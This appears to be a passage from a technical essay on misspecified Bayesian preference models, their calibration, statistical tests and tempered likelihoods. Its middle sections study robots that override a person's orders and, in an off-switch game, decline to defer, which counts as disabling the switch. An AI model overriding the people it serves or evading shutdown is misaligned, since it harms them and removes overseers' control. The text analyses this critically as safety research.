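Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of a misspecified posterior for models with a fixed number of parameters. Under regularity conditions, it approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance

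V⁻¹ / n

where n is the number of answers and V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at the best fit. But if someone collected many datasets of the same size, the estimate would vary between them with covariance

V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n

where D is the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient for a single answer. In a correct model D equals V, so the two formulas agree. In a misspecified model they can differ, and a 95% credible interval may then contain the best-fitting value more or less than 95% of the time. For example, if a model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the true figure is 3, the interval for their mean is right only 49% of the time. If the true figure is 0.5, it is right almost always.

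The same posterior can be overconfident about one quantity and too cautious about another. In the earlier lapse example, a person chose the preferred option 90% of the time for every pair among A, B and C. By the formulas above, the Bradley-Terry model's 95% interval for A's lead over C contains the best-fitting value 91% of the time, while its interval for the difference between B and an even chance of A or C contains it 98% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise finds that credible sets can be overconfident or too cautious, depending on the true distribution.

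Repeated answers from the same people can cause a larger error. If 100 people each answer one question ten times and never change their minds, the 1,000 answers contain only as much information as 100. A model that treats them as independent gives a 95% interval that is too narrow by a factor of √10 and contains the true value only 46% of the time. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes correcting interval widths by bagging, which means refitting the model to resampled copies of the data and combining the results. In this example the modeller would have to resample people, not answers.

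Correcting the width of an interval doesn't change the estimate at its centre. In the crowd where 60% prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10, B is better on average by 3.4 units. If 1,000 people answer once each and split 600 to 400, the Bradley-Terry estimate of A's lead is ln(600/400) = 0.405. Its standard error is 1/√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.065, which gives a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.53. That interval has the correct width for the best-fitting lead, yet the posterior probability that B has the higher reward is less than one in a billion. The estimate, interval and posterior probability would be the same if the minority preferred B by 1 unit, or by 1,000.

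In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior of a misspecified nonparametric model, such as a GP, also concentrates near the best fit, under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model.

### An objection that looks like noise

A confident posterior matters most when a system acts on it and the person objects. Suppose a household robot decides whether its owner takes an umbrella. It has watched her choose on 1,000 days, 600 of them dry, but its data don't include the weather. On dry days she prefers leaving the umbrella by 1 unit, and on wet days she prefers taking it by 10. The fitted reward for leaving it is again 0.405 higher than for taking it.

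On a wet day she tells the robot to hand her the umbrella. If her request is counted as one more answer, the lead falls from 0.405 to 0.403, and it would take 200 such requests in a row to bring it to zero. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will ask for the umbrella 40% of the time, and it treats every such request as noise. Under the model, overriding her gains 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.16 units a day, but it actually leaves her worse off by 0.4 × 10, or 4 units a day.

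In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with a robot that infers a reward from the orders it receives and then does whatever that reward favours. If the model is right and the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on the posterior mean of the reward gets more reward on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

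That result depends on the model being right. In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose reward lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct features, and eventually outperformed blind obedience. One reason missing features cause disobedience is that, as in the golf example, there may be no weighted sum of the remaining features that ranks the ordered action first, so the robot never follows the order. A GP reward can remove this cause of disobedience because it can favour such an action. In the umbrella example, it can do so only if its inputs include the weather.

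Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood reward should follow almost any first order, since some reward nearly always makes that order the best action. Their robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a reward fitted to that order alone would have led it to comply. If the share that pass is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robot with missing features and did not harm the others. But a reward with a free value for every action can justify any first order, so the test would never flag a problem, and one of the few visible signs of missing features would be lost.

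They also found that assuming the wrong amount of noise doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated reward. The wrong assumption can change the actions of a robot that acts on its posterior mean, as a GP-based one normally would, because the prior doesn't rescale with the estimate.

### Deferring to someone who can switch the robot off

Benavoli and colleagues put GP preference learning into the off-switch game. A person sends the robot a set of comparisons, and the robot fits a GP to them. It can then carry out a new plan, keep things as they are, or defer, in which case the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. They treat any choice not to defer as disabling the off-switch. Their main result has four cases:

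| | Robot certain of the utility | Robot uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends |

For the last case, suppose the new plan leads by m under the posterior, the lead has variance V, and the person's choices have noise variance 2σ². With S = √(V + 2σ²), their formulas imply that deferring beats carrying out the plan by

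(V/S) × φ(m/S) − m × Φ(−m/S)

The first term rises with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is a penalty for the chance that the person rejects the plan. With m = 0.5 and 2σ² = 1, the robot defers only while the standard deviation of the lead is above about 0.77. If it assumed a noise variance of 0.01, it would defer until the standard deviation fell to about 0.23. Overestimating how often people err therefore makes a robot override them sooner.

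In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used only the most probable utility never deferred. Robots that used the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation or the skewed posterior all deferred some of the time, and the differences among them were small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't rely on models that ignore uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues reach similar conclusions for a person who can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by no more than a threshold. They count the outcome of deferring as both options at once, minus a small penalty for imprecision. If the robot is certain that the two utilities are that close, deferring is always worse. With several utilities, the robot's actions may not be comparable. They expect a robot to defer more often in that setting, because several utilities are harder to learn than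 one. They also show that if sending messages reduces the person's utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

Tracking uncertainty is necessary here but not sufficient. In the game, the robot has the right prior and the right amount of noise, but Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a shared prior is unlikely in practice. The umbrella robot is uncertain in the required sense, with a standard deviation of 0.065, yet it still overrides its owner. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident.

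### Calibration by size of gap

The most direct test of a response model uses comparisons that weren't used to fit it. The modeller groups them by the predicted gap in reward and checks how often the leading option, the one with the higher predicted reward, wins in each group. In the lapse example, the leading option wins more often than predicted when the gap is small and less often when it is large, which suggests lapses. A single average over all pairs would hide most of this pattern, because the predicted rate is 87.9% and the actual rate is 90%.

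This check doesn't take much data. With n answers comparing A and C, A's observed share of wins has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). When n is about 90, two standard errors equal the difference between the actual 0.900 and the predicted 0.963. If the model were right, C would win nine or more of 90 comparisons less than 1% of the time. But the check needs answers about an easy pair, and active querying avoids easy pairs.

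If the comparisons form no loops, a model can pass this test with a badly wrong reward, as in the RewardUQ example where a lead of 6 shrank to 2.9.

### Tests that need no fitted reward

Some tests apply to the choice probabilities directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model odds multiply, so for any three options

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

In the lapse example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. About 30 answers per pair are enough to separate the two sides by two standard errors on a log scale. A person who follows a probit model, with gaps of one noise unit between neighbouring options, also breaks the rule, but detecting this would take about 1,300 answers per pair. With enough data, a test of the product rule will reject a model whose errors hardly matter, so the size of the violation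 is more informative than its statistical significance.

A failed product rule doesn't show whether another link would work. For that there is a condition on four options, which goes back to Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. If the probability of a choice is any strictly increasing function of the difference in utility, then

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d)

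Both statements mean that u(a) + u(d) is at least u(b) + u(c), so neither depends on the shape of the link. In *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, Ryan (2015) credits Debreu with a simple set of sufficient conditions for such a utility to exist.

Suppose the better of two recipes wins 88% of the time and the better of two pieces of legal advice wins 73%. If both pairs share a link function, the recipes must differ more in reward than the pieces of advice do. The better recipe should then win more often against the better advice than the worse recipe does against the worse advice. If those win rates are actually 27% and 50%, no shared link can fit, however flexible. This could happen if the pieces of advice differed in reward by twice as much as the recipes but were much harder to judge. Chatbot datasets usually lack the comparisons between recipes and advice that this test needs.

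The lapse example also violates the condition, because A beats B exactly as often as it beats C even though B and C are not equally good. No realistic dataset would reveal the violation, since a link that rises very slightly between the two gaps would fit just as well. In that case, estimating the link is a reasonable next step.

### Formal tests on many options

With many options, checking triples one at a time gives too many chances of a false alarm. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a single test for all of them. The test can be described with a token that moves among the options. At each step, the token's current option is compared with a random other option, and the token moves there with a probability proportional to that other option's chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when, for every pair of options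 a and b, the token moves from a to b as often as from b to a in the long run.

In the lapse example, the token moves from B to A 116 times for every 82 times it moves from A to B. On net, it circulates from A to C to B and back to A, although the person's preferences contain no cycle.

With n options and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure from the model that the test can detect shrinks as 1/√(nk), so adding options makes the test more sensitive even if k stays the same. Neither this test nor any other can check the model on pairs that nobody has compared.

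A later paper by the same researchers, *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025), gives a test that works for any link chosen in advance, including probit. The test fits the rewards to half the data and measures how far the predictions are from the results in the other half. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the same measure over simulated datasets in which the model is true.

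Makur and Singh applied this test to many random splits of data from a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two chatbots. For small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, the test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits, under both the logistic and the probit link. With 21 chatbots, it did so in about 60%.

Each chatbot had its own free reward, so the misfit didn't come from a restrictive formula such as a weighted sum. But some of it may have causes other than the link. The analysis recorded which answer people saw first, so a habit of favouring the first answer would add to the misfit. Some chatbots may also be better at code and others at poetry, and a reward that took the prompt as an input could represent that difference. The test becomes more sensitive as the number of chatbots grows, so the misfit may not be much worse in the larger group.

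### Is there a consistent order at all?

If the modeller needs only a ranking, a weaker requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, is enough. It says that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The usual tests look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find such evidence doesn't show that the requirement holds, since the dataset may be too small. Toyoda's test instead lets the modeller claim transitivity only if the data rule out a violation.

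In the lapse example, if each pair gets ten answers and nine go the usual way, the test statistic is 7.36. The threshold is 4.23 at the 5% level and 7.29 at the 1% level, so 30 answers are enough to establish a consistent order. The renter whose choices among three flats formed a cycle would score zero no matter how many times she answered. The test requires the same number of comparisons for every pair and loses power when preferences are close to even.

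If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, a stronger form of transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this on choices made by language models, using a null model that assumed no particular shape for the link function. It found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset, and concluded that sampling noise around a single ranking can't explain them.

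The strong form can fail even when there is a single ranking, if some options are noisier than others. For example, three options could have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and normal noise with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first then beats the second 63% of the time and the second nearly always beats the third, but the first beats the third only 75% of the time. A modeller who finds such a violation should therefore try a model with unequal noise before giving up on a single utility. The study's data come from language models, so they don't show how often people's choices would fail the same test.

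### The error that no comparison can reveal

All of these tests use only the probabilities of people's choices, so none of them can detect the error about stakes. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by one unit and 40% prefer B by k units. The value of k doesn't affect the probability of any dataset, but A is better on average if k is below 1.5 and B is better if k is above it.

Noisy answers don't help if the noise grows in proportion to the stakes, because choices depend only on the ratio of stakes to noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assumes a noise scale of 1 when it derives the Bradley-Terry model.

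In terms of the earlier inequality, based on the argument by Hong and colleagues, the tests measure only the mismatch that remains as poor fit. They miss the mismatch that the reward has absorbed, which causes the damage.

Other evidence can reveal the stakes:

- **The missing context.** If the robot records the weather, its owner's choices separate into two consistent patterns. Her objections are a good place to look for such context, because they all fall on wet days. A robot that treats objections as noise has no reason to check.
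- **Choices made in advance.** Asked to commit for a whole month before seeing the forecast, she would take the umbrella every day, since 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 1. This is also a comparison, but between plans instead of between A and B on a given day.
- **Gambles.** In the lapse example, asking whether someone prefers B or an even chance of A or C helps to settle where B lies between them. Debreu (1958), in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*, treats utilities based on gambles of this kind.
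- **Sacrifices.** How much money or time people would give up to get their preferred option indicates how strongly they want it.

Advance choices and gambles show how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other, but not how their strength compares with another person's. Money and time provide a common scale only if the modeller assumes that a pound or an hour is worth the same to everyone, but a pound is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

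### Giving the data less weight

If a modeller suspects the response model but has no better one, it may seem prudent to make the posterior less confident. A tempered likelihood does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

p(r | choices) ∝ p(choices | r)^η × p(r)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. For values in between, the data count as if there were only η times as many answers.

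Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this can repair a serious failure. In their simulations, about half the data points lay exactly on a flat line and the rest were scattered around it with normal noise. The model assumed the same noise everywhere and allowed polynomials of different degrees. The flat line was both the true average and the best fit, but as data accumulated, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves. The usual theorems about convergence to the best fit therefore depend on conditions that can fail in simple problems.

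Their method, SafeBayes, picks η by how well the tempered posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. In one example with 100 points, it chose about 0.4, and the fitted curve was much better. They caution that more work is needed to find out whether such failures occur in real data. Preference data often have uneven noise, as with recipes and legal advice, and a flexible reward lets the posterior put weight on many complicated curves. But their experiments used numerical measurements, so it is uncertain how far the problem carries over to comparisons.

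Tempering also helps with repeated answers. When 100 people each give the same answer ten times, η = 0.1 restores the posterior's correct width. No single η can fix the lapse example, because the posterior there is too narrow in one direction and too wide in another. Correcting the interval for A's lead over C requires η = 0.77, while correcting the one for B against the gamble requires η = 1.52.

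Tempering helps even less with stakes. With η = 0.4, the interval for A's lead in the 600-to-400 split widens from 0.28–0.53 to 0.21–0.61, but the centre stays at 0.405, and 2,500 answers would restore the original width. A robot using this posterior would defer to its owner for longer before starting to override her. SafeBayes probably wouldn't lower η here, because it does so only when the posterior fails to concentrate, and a Bradley-Terry model fits a 60–40 split perfectly.
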